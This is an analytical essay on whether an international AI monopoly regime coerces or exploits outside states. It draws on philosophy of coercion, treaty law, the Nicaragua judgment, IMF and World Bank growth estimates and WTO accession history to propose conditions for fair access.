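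## Is withholding benefits coercion?

A government that closes its AI programme to get access to new medicines has made a choice, but critics may say it was coerced. If they are right, that counts against the regime even if the pressure works. Most people think coercion is wrong unless something justifies it, and a government coerced into joining would feel less bound by the agreement.

### Threats, offers and baselines

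Most later philosophers started from the account in Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969). On his account, roughly, one party coerces another if it credibly announces that it will make an action less attractive and the other avoids the action partly for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* points out that an ordinary offer has the same structure. A robber and a company selling a lifesaving drug could both propose "your money or your life". Likewise, a monopoly that offers to sell a vaccine to states that join is also announcing that it will not sell the vaccine to states that stay out.

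Philosophers distinguish threats from offers by comparing the result of refusing with a baseline, the situation the recipient would otherwise be in. A robber makes a threat because someone who refuses ends up worse off than if the robber had never appeared. A travel agent selling a package holiday makes an offer because someone who turns it down is no worse off than before.

Whether an AI regime coerces outside states by withholding benefits depends on which baseline one chooses. Suppose the sole developer discovers a malaria vaccine and its members decide to sell it only to one another.

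| Baseline | What an outside state would have had | "Join or go without" is |
|---|---|---|
| The past | No such vaccine | An offer |
| A world with competing AI developers | Perhaps a similar vaccine, on sale to anyone | A threat, if the vaccine would have existed |
| What members owe the state | The vaccine, if its people have a right to it | A threat if they have that right, otherwise an offer |

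Nozick saw that baselines could conflict. He imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does an unpleasant task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick resolved the conflict by using whichever baseline the recipient prefers.

That works for the slave because no one could reasonably dispute his claim not to be beaten, but it works less well for governments. A state that used to buy chips would point to past sales, and one that had never bought any would say that members owed it a share, which is what members dispute.

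Using the past as the baseline also gives odd results about what members should withhold. Companies already sell AI chips to many countries, so a ban would take something away from those countries and count as a threat. Withholding a newly discovered vaccine would not count as a threat, because they never had it. Yet the chip ban is much easier to justify, since chips are dangerous and the vaccine is harmless.

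Alan Wertheimer argues in his book, also called *Coercion* (1987), that a proposal coerces someone if it threatens to leave them worse off than they ought to be and they have no reasonable choice but to give in. The first condition often depends on whether carrying out the threat would violate their rights. An outside state would struggle to show that it had a right to another country's chips. It would have a better claim to an essential drug, given the right to benefit from science, and if only the sole developer made the drug, the state would also have no reasonable choice but to give in.

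Wertheimer also thinks different baselines suit different questions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*. A court deciding whether a treaty binds a state might therefore use a different baseline from a critic asking whether members behaved decently.

### Refusing to share and blocking the alternatives

A group of countries could build advanced AI together, keep the results and leave everyone else free to build their own. An outside state would be roughly as well off as it would have been without the project, though its software companies might lose customers. The state could call the group selfish, but hardly coercive unless the group owed it a share.

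The members of a sole developer cannot use this defence, because their regime also bans rivals. When members close their own laboratories, outside states lose companies they might have bought from. If members also withhold chips, as they would under MIRI's draft, those states lose the means to build advanced AI themselves.

Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, argues that an offer can be coercive even when the recipient welcomes it. Such an offer is coercive only if there is a feasible alternative that the recipient would strongly prefer to their present situation, and the party making the offer is preventing them from having it.

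Zimmerman illustrates this with two factory owners on an island. One kidnaps a man, abandons him on the beach and the next day offers him a terrible job that will keep him from starving. The other finds the man there and offers him an equally bad job. Zimmerman holds that only the kidnapper coerces the man, because only the kidnapper took away the better jobs on the mainland, and that the other owner merely exploits him.

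In another of Zimmerman's examples, which is closer to an AI monopoly, a seller quietly corners the market in penicillin and then charges an infected patient an outrageous price. Zimmerman is inclined to call this coercion. If all the other penicillin had been destroyed through no action of the seller's, he would call the same price exploitation. By this reasoning, an AI monopoly could be coercive if a treaty created it by shutting down rivals, but would be at most exploitative if it arose from economies of scale, as Emery-Xu and colleagues thought possible.

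The feasibility condition limits the charge of coercion to options a state could actually have had. A small island state could never have trained a leading model, so the regime has not taken that option away. But the regime does prevent it from buying access from several competing companies, which it could otherwise have done.

It is harder to say whether refusing to sell chips prevents a state from building AI or only fails to help it. Zimmerman faces the same difficulty in the case of workers and supporters in Youngstown, Ohio, who tried to buy a steel plant that its owner was closing. A study had found the plan workable, but they could not raise the money. He leaves open whether those who controlled the capital prevented the purchase or only failed to help. A single country that declines to sell its own chips resembles a lender unwilling to fund the purchase. Countries that agree not to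 sell, and press others to refuse too, are more like the seller who corners the market in penicillin.

If members have blocked the alternatives, they also cannot excuse harsh terms by saying that a better offer would cost too much. Zimmerman allows that excuse to a party that has merely failed to help, but not to one that has actively prevented the better alternative, just as a slave owner cannot refuse to free a slave because of the expense.

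Motives may matter too. In another of Zimmerman's examples, two prosecutors offer a drug suspect a plea bargain. One believes he can prove the serious charge he has brought. The other knows his case is weak and brought the charge to scare the suspect into a deal. Zimmerman thinks only the second coerces the suspect, though he is unsure whether intention always matters. Members would resemble the first prosecutor if they banned rival training because they feared a catastrophe, and the second if they exaggerated the danger to win customers.

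The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this dispute may be more about words than substance. The kidnapping coerces the man on the island, whatever one calls the job offer that follows. If so, an outside state's complaint about coercion should be about the ban on rival development, and whether the regime sells access on fair terms is a separate question.

### Is anyone entitled to build dangerous AI?

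Defenders of a ban can reply that no state is entitled to do something that endangers everyone. Under Wertheimer's test, stopping such a state does not coerce it, because the state ends up no worse off than it ought to be. Zimmerman's test does not depend on rights, so the ban might still be coercive, but coercion can be justified, as when police use it against violent people. Under either test, members may stop the activity if it is dangerous enough.

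If open competition would probably have ended in disaster, outside states should not strongly prefer a market of rival developers to the monopoly, and they have lost less by not having one.

MIRI's draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* makes a strong form of this reply, calling even a 10 per cent risk of human extinction unacceptable. But its training limit would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which took roughly four and five times the computation it allows. Both came out in 2025, and neither release caused a catastrophe. MIRI answers that nobody knows where the danger begins, and that better methods will make models trained at the limit more capable by the time a treaty takes effect. That is a good reason for caution, but a state that stops at a cautious limit may be giving up something harmless, so it can reasonably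 ask for something in return.

The reply also fits a halt better than a monopoly. Under MIRI's draft, the members would stop too, and the United States would give up its lead. Under a monopoly, the members would keep building systems they consider too dangerous for anyone else to build. They can argue that one careful developer is safer than several racing ones, but outside states would bear some of the remaining risk, which strengthens their claim to some of the benefits.

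Even if the reply justifies banning dangerous training, it does not justify withholding harmless benefits. Police may take a gun from a man who threatens his neighbours, but his threats give a pharmacist no reason to refuse him insulin.

A defender of exclusion might object that penalties are often unrelated to the offence. A court can fine a dangerous driver as well as take away his licence, and members could similarly withhold translation software from a government running a forbidden AI programme. But a state that stays outside because it is poor or distrustful, and has no such programme, has done nothing to deserve a penalty. Withholding medicine also differs from a fine because it mainly harms patients rather than the offender.

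Members might still blame the government for refusing to join. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Stephen White (2017) argues that a threat can be wrong because it makes its target responsible for whether the threatener carries it out. Members do this when they announce that patients will get a drug only when their government signs. The members control the supply, but they make the government answerable for the members' own refusal to provide the drug.

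### Exploitation

Exploitation can occur without any threat, in a deal that leaves both sides better off. Suppose a service costs the sole developer $10 million to supply and is worth $100 million to an outside state. At a price of $95 million, the state gains $5 million and the developer gains $85 million. The state would rather buy than go without, but it could fairly complain about the price, especially if it had no alternative.

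A complaint of coercion is about how the state came to need the deal, whereas a complaint of exploitation is about how the two sides divide the gains. A lower price would address the exploitation but would not bring back the suppliers that the regime closed. Banning the sale would help nobody, since the state would lose even its $5 million.

Joan McGregor, another philosopher, does not accept this distinction. She argues that a party with far greater bargaining power can coerce a weaker one simply by taking advantage of that power, provided the weaker party depends on the stronger one and faces a serious harm, such as loss of life or health. On her account, it doesn't matter whether a treaty or economies of scale created the monopoly. A monopolist could coerce its customers through price alone if it sold an essential medicine, but probably not if it sold accounting software.

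### What international law forbids

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state outside it without that state's consent. Members of an AI regime therefore could not make a training limit legally binding on an outside state by writing it into their own treaty. They would need that state's agreement or another source of law, such as a binding UN Security Council resolution, which any permanent member could veto. But Article 34 does not oblige members to sell anything to outside states.

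It also means that outside states could not automatically enforce a promise of humanitarian help in the members' treaty. Under Articles 36 and 37, however, members can deliberately grant outside states a right, and the law presumes that those states agree unless they indicate otherwise. If members intended the right to be permanent, they cannot later withdraw it without the outside state's consent. A regime that wanted its humanitarian minimum to be credible could word it as a permanent right.

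Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if a state signed it because of a threat or use of force that violated the principles of the UN Charter. During the negotiations, 19 states, mostly from Africa, Asia and Latin America, wanted "force" to include economic and political pressure. Western governments objected that this would make many treaties easy to challenge. The conference instead adopted a separate, non-binding declaration that condemns the use of military, political or economic pressure to coerce a state into a treaty but does not make any treaty void.

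A state that joined an AI regime to get chips would therefore find it very hard to argue that its signature was invalid. A state that joined because members had threatened to bomb its data centres would have a much better argument, unless the Security Council had authorised the threat. That argument might still fail in practice. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under the threat of American air strikes, and the other members have treated it as bound.

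The leading case on economic pressure is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). The United States had armed the contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. It had also ended aid to Nicaragua, cut imports of Nicaraguan sugar, used its influence to block development loans and, in May 1985, imposed a trade embargo. Nicaragua argued that these economic measures amounted to intervention in its internal affairs.

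The International Court of Justice held that the United States' economic measures against Nicaragua did not breach the customary rule against intervention, and that a state need not keep trading with another unless a treaty or some other legal duty requires it. But the United States had signed such a treaty with Nicaragua in 1956, and the court found by twelve votes to three that the trade embargo breached it. The treaty allowed exceptions for essential security interests, but the judges were not persuaded that the embargo was necessary to protect them.

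An outside state challenging an AI embargo would therefore do best to argue that it broke a trade agreement. Members would probably invoke national security, which is more plausible for advanced chips than for a cancer drug. The ruling is a limited precedent because the United States did not take part in this stage of the case and the judges considered only the measures before them. They did not decide whether it would be coercion for a monopoly to cut off an essential technology everywhere.

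The judges also considered American aid to the contras that Congress had described as humanitarian. They held that strictly humanitarian aid to people in another country is not unlawful intervention, whatever side those people support. But it must aim to relieve suffering and protect life and health, and it must go to everyone in need without discrimination. Members of an AI regime could therefore offer medicines to people in an outside state without unlawfully intervening, but the ruling would not cover sending them only to a province that wanted to join. The ruling permits such aid without requiring it, and it does not settle whether aid workers may enter against a government's wishes.

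### Using benefits to extract other concessions

Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful AI states could use benefit sharing to push poorer countries into bad deals. These states could restrict technologies that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to ease the restrictions in return for an agreement that mainly protects their own lead. After a few years, the restrictions might seem normal and the offer generous. In a parallel case that Zimmerman discusses, a dictator takes away his subjects' civil liberties, then gives them back a few at a time as rewards for unpleasant tasks.

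The other danger develops more slowly. A country might accept cheap access to models, build its public services around them and later be told to change some policy or lose access. By then access would be part of the normal course of events, so the demand would count as a threat even by Nozick's simplest baseline. The country's original consent would not change that, unless it had agreed to this condition from the start.

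Dennis and colleagues describe possibilities, not documented cases of AI coercion. They list diplomatic support, on AI and other issues, among the things leading AI states may want in return for sharing. They also give examples of restrictive conditions, such as a requirement to use only the provider's cloud service or a ban on developing competing models. A sole developer's members would have a safety argument for banning dangerous models, but not for requiring a country to host its tax records with a particular company.

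### Conditions for fair pressure

Members could make their pressure on outside states fairer by keeping membership open, tying the burdens they impose to safety, making no unrelated demands and giving those states a say in the rules.

Open entry means that any state that meets published conditions can join. Without it, pressure makes little sense, because a state cannot escape the penalty by doing what members say they want. Forethought's draft lacks open entry, since members can vote to keep out a state that meets the conditions. If members fear that a hostile government would join to steal models, they could admit it but withhold the most sensitive material. Open entry is not enough on its own, because a robber's victim can also escape the threat by handing over the money. It still matters what members demand and what they threaten.

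If burdens have to be tied to safety, members can withhold chips from a state that refuses inspectors, but not malaria tablets. A regime limited to safety measures might therefore fail to bring in a state with a modest AI programme that would have joined under the threat of full exclusion. It would lose less influence over a state with an advanced programme, which would probably stay out either way.

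Members could also stretch "safety" to cover almost anything. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists visa bans among the usual forms of international pressure. Refusing a visa to an engineer who wants to learn to train large models could protect safety, but refusing one to a violinist from the same country would not. Publishing safety reasons, as suggested earlier for the members-only core, would help if someone outside the regime had the power to review them.

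The condition against unrelated demands would stop members from asking for UN votes, mining rights or military bases in exchange for AI. It also fits the Nicaragua judgment, under which intervention is unlawful when it uses coercion over matters a state may decide for itself, such as foreign policy. But governments often bargain over several subjects at once, and a poor state might gladly trade minerals for computing power. The condition should restrict what members may demand under threat of withholding benefits, but let outside states propose wider deals.

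Private pressure would be harder to prevent. Under a draft like Forethought's, a member could privately ask a state for a favour in exchange for voting that it is in good standing. An independent panel applying published criteria would make such deals harder than a political vote would.

Dennis and colleagues call for poorer countries to help design benefit sharing, partly because technical conditions can limit how freely these countries use what they receive. MIRI's draft would initially put only the United States and China in charge, though MIRI expects that other states with significant power or leverage over AI might join them. MIRI wants to limit the number of governments that must agree to change the rules, so that those in charge can respond quickly. But this would give the least say to the states with the least leverage, which are the easiest to coerce.

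Giving every outside state a vote would let states weaken limits they had never accepted. A more modest voice would include notice of new rules, a chance to object, written reasons and an appeal to people whom members do not control. In an emergency, members could act first and let a wider body review the rule within a few months. Outside states would have no veto, but members that refused to supply them would have to defend that decision to someone who gained nothing from it.

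## Do unequal terms fix a lasting divide?

Terms that look fair in any one year could still leave outside states far behind after 20 years. An outside state might receive vaccines, buy cheap software and have a right of appeal, while its economy falls steadily further behind the members' economies.

A state outside the monopoly would probably be poor, unless it had stayed out by choice. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 80 countries with a published national AI strategy by mid-2026, but Rwanda was the only one of the 25 low-income countries to have one. A government without the staff to write a strategy would struggle to inspect data centres and report on them to an international body.

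Meanwhile, members would use AI to raise their output and invest some of the extra income in more AI. By the time the poor state was ready to join, the founders might have divided the ownership among themselves and written the rules in their own favor. A delay caused by a shortage of officials would then have led to a lasting difference in wealth.

### What 20 years outside could cost

Suppose average income is $20,000 in the member states and $5,000 in an outside state. If income grows by 5 per cent a year for members and 2 per cent for the outsider, after 20 years the figures will be about $53,000 and $7,400. Members' average income will then be just over seven times the outsider's, up from four times.

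Joining late would stop the gap from widening but would not close it. If the outside state joined after ten years and then grew at 5 per cent like the members, the members would stay more than five times as rich. To get back to the original ratio, it would have to grow at 7 per cent for about 15 years while the members grew at 5 per cent.

The example makes three strong assumptions: that membership accounts for the whole difference in growth, that the difference lasts for 20 years, and that the outside state never catches up by copying. Richer members would also buy more from their neighbours, and many uses of AI raise income once rather than every year. For example, a program that halves the cost of collecting taxes won't halve it again the following year.

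The example is also fast by historical standards. According to the World Bank, Britain was roughly four times richer per person than India at the start of the Industrial Revolution and ten times richer by the end of the 20th century. The ratio took about two centuries to grow 2.5-fold, and Britain ruled India for much of that time.

### The gap in use, computing and growth

AI has spread unusually quickly. The World Bank estimates that steam engines took about 80 years to reach poorer countries and computers about 20, whereas middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. But the poorest countries are far behind. By April 2025, nearly 25 per cent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT, compared with about 5 per cent in middle-income countries and 0.7 per cent in low-income ones. *The Next Great Divergence*, a report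 by the UN Development Programme (UNDP), puts use of AI tools in general at two in three people in some high-income economies and close to 5 per cent in many low-income countries.

Computing power is even more concentrated. Researchers at Oxford University found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. According to the World Bank, five American technology companies plan about $775 billion of capital spending in 2026, more than Argentina's annual output.

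The effect on growth is harder to measure. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, models what AI might add to each region's output. In its high-growth scenario, output after ten years is 5.4 per cent higher in the United States than it would have been without AI, and 2.7 per cent higher in low-income countries. In its low-growth scenario, the figures are 1.8 and 0.9 per cent.

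Every country in the model has unrestricted access to AI, so lack of access can't explain this difference. Low-income countries gain less because more of their people do farm or manual work, where AI helps less, and because they have weaker digital networks, skills and institutions. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, reports a similar pattern in the short run.

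Cerutti and his co-authors also tested a scenario close to partial exclusion, in which export restrictions and similar barriers halved the productivity gains from AI in low-income countries and in emerging economies other than China. The United States then gained more than three times as much as low-income countries. Emerging economies lost more than low-income countries did, because they had been better placed to use AI.

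These effects are much smaller than in the 5 and 2 per cent example, where the ratio of incomes rises by a third in ten years. In the IMF model's high-growth scenario, the ratio rises by less than 3 per cent with full access and by a little over 3.5 per cent with restricted access. It would rise by only about 5 per cent even if low-income countries gained nothing from AI. The claim that unequal terms would fix a lasting divide therefore depends on AI becoming far more powerful than the model assumes. Supporters of a sole developer expect AI to become that powerful, so they can't easily dismiss the claim by citing today's modest estimates.

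Early growth figures show that the main exporters of AI hardware, Malaysia, South Korea, Taiwan and Thailand, have gained first. Their growth in early 2026 was on average 4.4 percentage points higher than the IMF had forecast for the quarter, while growth elsewhere fell slightly short, according to Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF* (2026). The four exporters gained by selling parts for AI, which few low-income countries can do. One quarter is weak evidence about the next 20 years, especially as a war was disrupting energy supplies at the time.

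The World Bank is more hopeful about the uses of AI. In *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), it estimates that AI could make workers meaningfully more productive in 16.2 per cent of jobs in developing economies, close to the 18.7 per cent in high-income countries. But it warns that gaps in electricity, internet access and skills could prevent those gains. In Sub-Saharan Africa, nearly a third of rural schools lack reliable electricity.

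### The divide that a monopoly would keep on purpose

Part of the divide would be deliberate. Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss a non-proliferation regime for AI, under which a few great powers keep an advanced technology and stop it from spreading. They warn that this could split the world into "haves" and "have-nots". Guaranteed access to the economic benefits would soften the split, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries without nuclear weapons to use nuclear technology. But they think some ranking of states is probably unavoidable, and that weaker states may need security guarantees as well as money.

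A true international monopoly would not leave the technology with a few governments, so in principle it need not rank states in this way. It would still separate the one body that can build advanced AI from everyone else. Members would want to preserve that technical gap for safety, since a large head start could deter rivals. That reason doesn't apply to a gap in income, so a regime could try to spread the income while keeping the technology in one place.

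Some states might also capture the monopoly and keep its benefits, even if the founding treaty promised everyone a share. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe two possible safeguards. One is a set of digital keys that would let several powers block a training run. The other is to put the data centres where any major power could destroy them. Both would reassure countries with advanced engineers or long-range missiles, but not a poor outside state, which would have no key and no means of striking the data centres.

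Rules written at the start can also outlast the conditions that produced them. Emery-Xu and his co-authors observe that institutions often mirror the balance of power at their creation and become more contested as that balance shifts. An outside state might grow richer over 20 years while the founders still held most of the votes.

Many countries are already missing from discussions of AI rules. In 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI looked at seven prominent initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none of them, while only seven took part in all. The second figure exaggerates the concentration because one initiative was a statement by the G7, a group of seven rich countries. Some of the others were also open only to certain countries, so countries were often absent because they weren't invited, not because they lacked staff.

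In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance that all member states can join. The 118 countries can speak there, but the Dialogue can't bind the companies or governments that build advanced AI.

### Would markets leave a smaller gap?

Defenders of a monopoly can reply that markets are already producing a divide. The World Bank describes how a pool of skilled people attracts companies and investors. Their money pays for more research and attracts more skilled people, so countries that are behind find it increasingly hard to catch up. A company that comes out ahead has no obligation to countries that didn't take part. A regime open to every state could give each member a share of the profits, as MAGIC proposes, and so narrow the gap that markets would leave.

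But markets also spread technology. Dennis and colleagues point out that software travels more easily than machinery and that growing populations and incomes make developing countries attractive customers. Advanced language models have become considerably cheaper to use, and several companies give models away. In Ghana, a tutoring service called Rori teaches mathematics by text message on basic phones. The World Bank reports that Rori produced nearly a full year of learning for about $5 a student.

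Competition helps to produce these low prices and free models, and the monopoly would face much less of it. Its members would therefore have to choose to share what companies now give away or sell cheaply to win customers. If they did, and any state could join, poor countries might do better under the monopoly than in an open market. If membership were open to them in theory but not in practice, poor countries could lose the benefits of competition without getting a share of the profits.

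### Joining the World Trade Organization late

The World Trade Organization (WTO) shows that an organization can be open to new members and still be hard to join. When it began in 1995, 128 countries and territories were entitled to become founding members. Any others have to agree terms with the existing members. An applicant has to answer questions about its laws and negotiate separately with every member that wants concessions. Because members decide by consensus, a single member can hold up an applicant's entry.

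By the end of 2024, 38 newcomers had completed this process. The Kyrgyz Republic took less than three years, China took 15, and Kazakhstan and Seychelles took almost 20. Newcomers in the late 1990s typically waited about five years, while most that joined after 2010 waited more than ten. The process may have become harder, or the easy cases may have finished first. Applicants cause some of the delay, for example by taking years to change their laws.

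For a small state, negotiating the terms of entry can itself be a burden. Vanuatu, a Pacific island country, applied to join the World Trade Organization in 1995, halted its application in 2001 over concerns about what members were asking for, and joined only in 2012.

Newcomers have often accepted heavier obligations than founders. WTO rules generally allow members to tax their exports, but to join, China had to promise to abolish such taxes on all but 84 products. It later lost two cases over taxes on raw materials and rare earths, partly because judges ruled that China could not use the WTO's general environmental exceptions to defend those taxes.

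Poor countries joining the WTO have faced tougher terms than founding members too. When Cambodia joined in 2004, it agreed to cap all its tariffs, at an average of about 19 per cent. Bangladesh, a founding member that the UN also classed as a least developed country, has capped less than a fifth of its tariffs.

Heavier obligations may still have benefited some newcomers. The economists Man-Keung Tang and Shang-Jin Wei (2009) found that joining the WTO or its predecessor tended to raise income, but only for countries that went through rigorous entry procedures. Those procedures often required wider economic reforms, which may explain the gains. Some obligations in an AI regime could work similarly, since a country that learned to inspect data centres might also attract investors. Higher fees or a smaller share of the profits would not help the newcomer in this way.

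### Making late entry easier

The regime could remove the simplest barrier by paying for lawyers, inspectors and monitoring equipment, much as the Multilateral Fund paid for substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals under the ozone treaty. For a country with only one or two large data centres, this would probably cost little compared with what the regime would spend on developing AI.

Helping the country to use AI once it had joined would cost much more. When Cerutti and colleagues tested what would happen if emerging and low-income countries became as well prepared for AI as the best-prepared country in their group, the gap with rich countries narrowed but did not close. *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026) finds that reforms that improve productivity and skills speed up adoption in developing economies and increase the growth they get from it. To close the income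 gap, a regime would therefore have to help pay for electricity, internet connections and schools, as well as inspectors.

A grace period helps latecomers only if it starts when they join. The WTO gave founding members that were developing countries until 2000 to apply most of its rules on intellectual property. China joined in 2001 and had to apply them immediately. An AI regime could give every poor member, say, five years from the date it joins before it must pay full contributions.

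A rule against worsening terms would go further by entitling a poor newcomer to the terms that a founder of similar income received. Members could tighten a safety rule for newcomers only if they tightened it for themselves too. For the rule to cover ownership, the founders would have to set shares aside, because they can't offer a newcomer the same stake if they have already divided all the shares among themselves.

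Because this rule could encourage states to wait, the regime could limit it to poor states without advanced AI programmes, whose delay would do little harm to safety.

Written standards may not be enough to protect applicants if members can still demand more. In 2012 the WTO set benchmarks for its poorest applicants, including an average ceiling of 35 per cent on most industrial tariffs. Liberia and Afghanistan joined four years later with overall average ceilings below 30 and 15 per cent respectively. They may have chosen low tariffs for their own reasons, but the benchmarks did not set the final terms. An AI regime could protect applicants better by letting an independent panel admit any state that met the published conditions.

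Restrictions on outside states could also have a review date. China's WTO entry terms let other members impose special limits on surges of Chinese goods, and that power expired as scheduled in 2013. Another clause let them use other countries' prices to judge whether Chinese goods were unfairly cheap. Part of that clause expired in 2016, but the United States continued the practice and the European Union adopted a new rule with a similar effect. Governments can therefore continue a policy after the specific power they relied on expires.

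Letting restrictions on dangerous items expire automatically would be reckless, because a deadlock among members could release large shipments of chips. The rules could instead require members to review those restrictions every few years and publish their reasons for keeping them. Restrictions on translation software or medical tools could lapse unless members voted to renew them.

### Access without a vote

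Generous access could reduce the income gap and still leave an outside state dependent. If its hospitals, tax office and schools all use the sole developer's models, the state can object when members raise the price or withdraw a service, but it has no vote. Wiaterek and Snoeij similarly criticize AI benefit-sharing today, arguing that the word "sharing" may conceal dependency.

Dennis and colleagues observe that most countries already rely on foreign AI that they have little influence over. The World Bank advises them to buy from suppliers in several countries and to design their systems so they can switch suppliers. Under a monopoly, this advice would no longer work for the newest models.

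The threat of losing access can discourage investment even if nobody carries it out. Before China joined the WTO, the United States charged Chinese goods the same low tariffs as goods from most other countries, but had to renew those rates every year. Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão (2017) estimated that ending this uncertainty accounted for more than a third of the growth in Chinese exports to the United States from 2000 to 2005. Chinese companies had more reason to invest once they could rely on the low rates. A company in an outside state might similarly hesitate to build a product on a model that members could withdraw next year.

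A vote would help a state only if it could affect decisions. Georgia, whose economy was less than a hundredth the size of Russia's, held up Russia's entry to the WTO until the two agreed in 2011 on how to monitor trade through breakaway Georgian regions. It could do this because the WTO worked by consensus. Under Forethought's plan, which ties votes to ownership, a poor member with a tiny stake would have little more control than an outside state, although it might have better legal rights.

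If every state had a veto, one government could block an urgent safety rule, or refuse a neighbour entry until the neighbour gave up some territory. A better compromise might be to require both a majority of poorer members and a majority of shares for decisions about prices and access. Decisions about dangerous training runs could follow different rules.

Outside states would need protection that did not rely on votes. They could ask for long contracts, independent arbitration and a notice period long enough to move essential services to another system. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest looking for states with enough market power to demand better terms, such as India, and studying what regional alliances could achieve. A group of outside states could refuse to buy unless all its members got the same contract. The group would have less leverage than it would today, because it couldn't threaten to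 switch to a rival developer, but the sole developer might still want its data and customers.

A state could also keep an older, downloadable model running on its own computers. If members cut off the state's access to their AI, its hospitals would still have a system, though a worse one. The state would need enough chips to run the older model and engineers to maintain it, so a regime that refused the state even small quantities of chips would make it more dependent.
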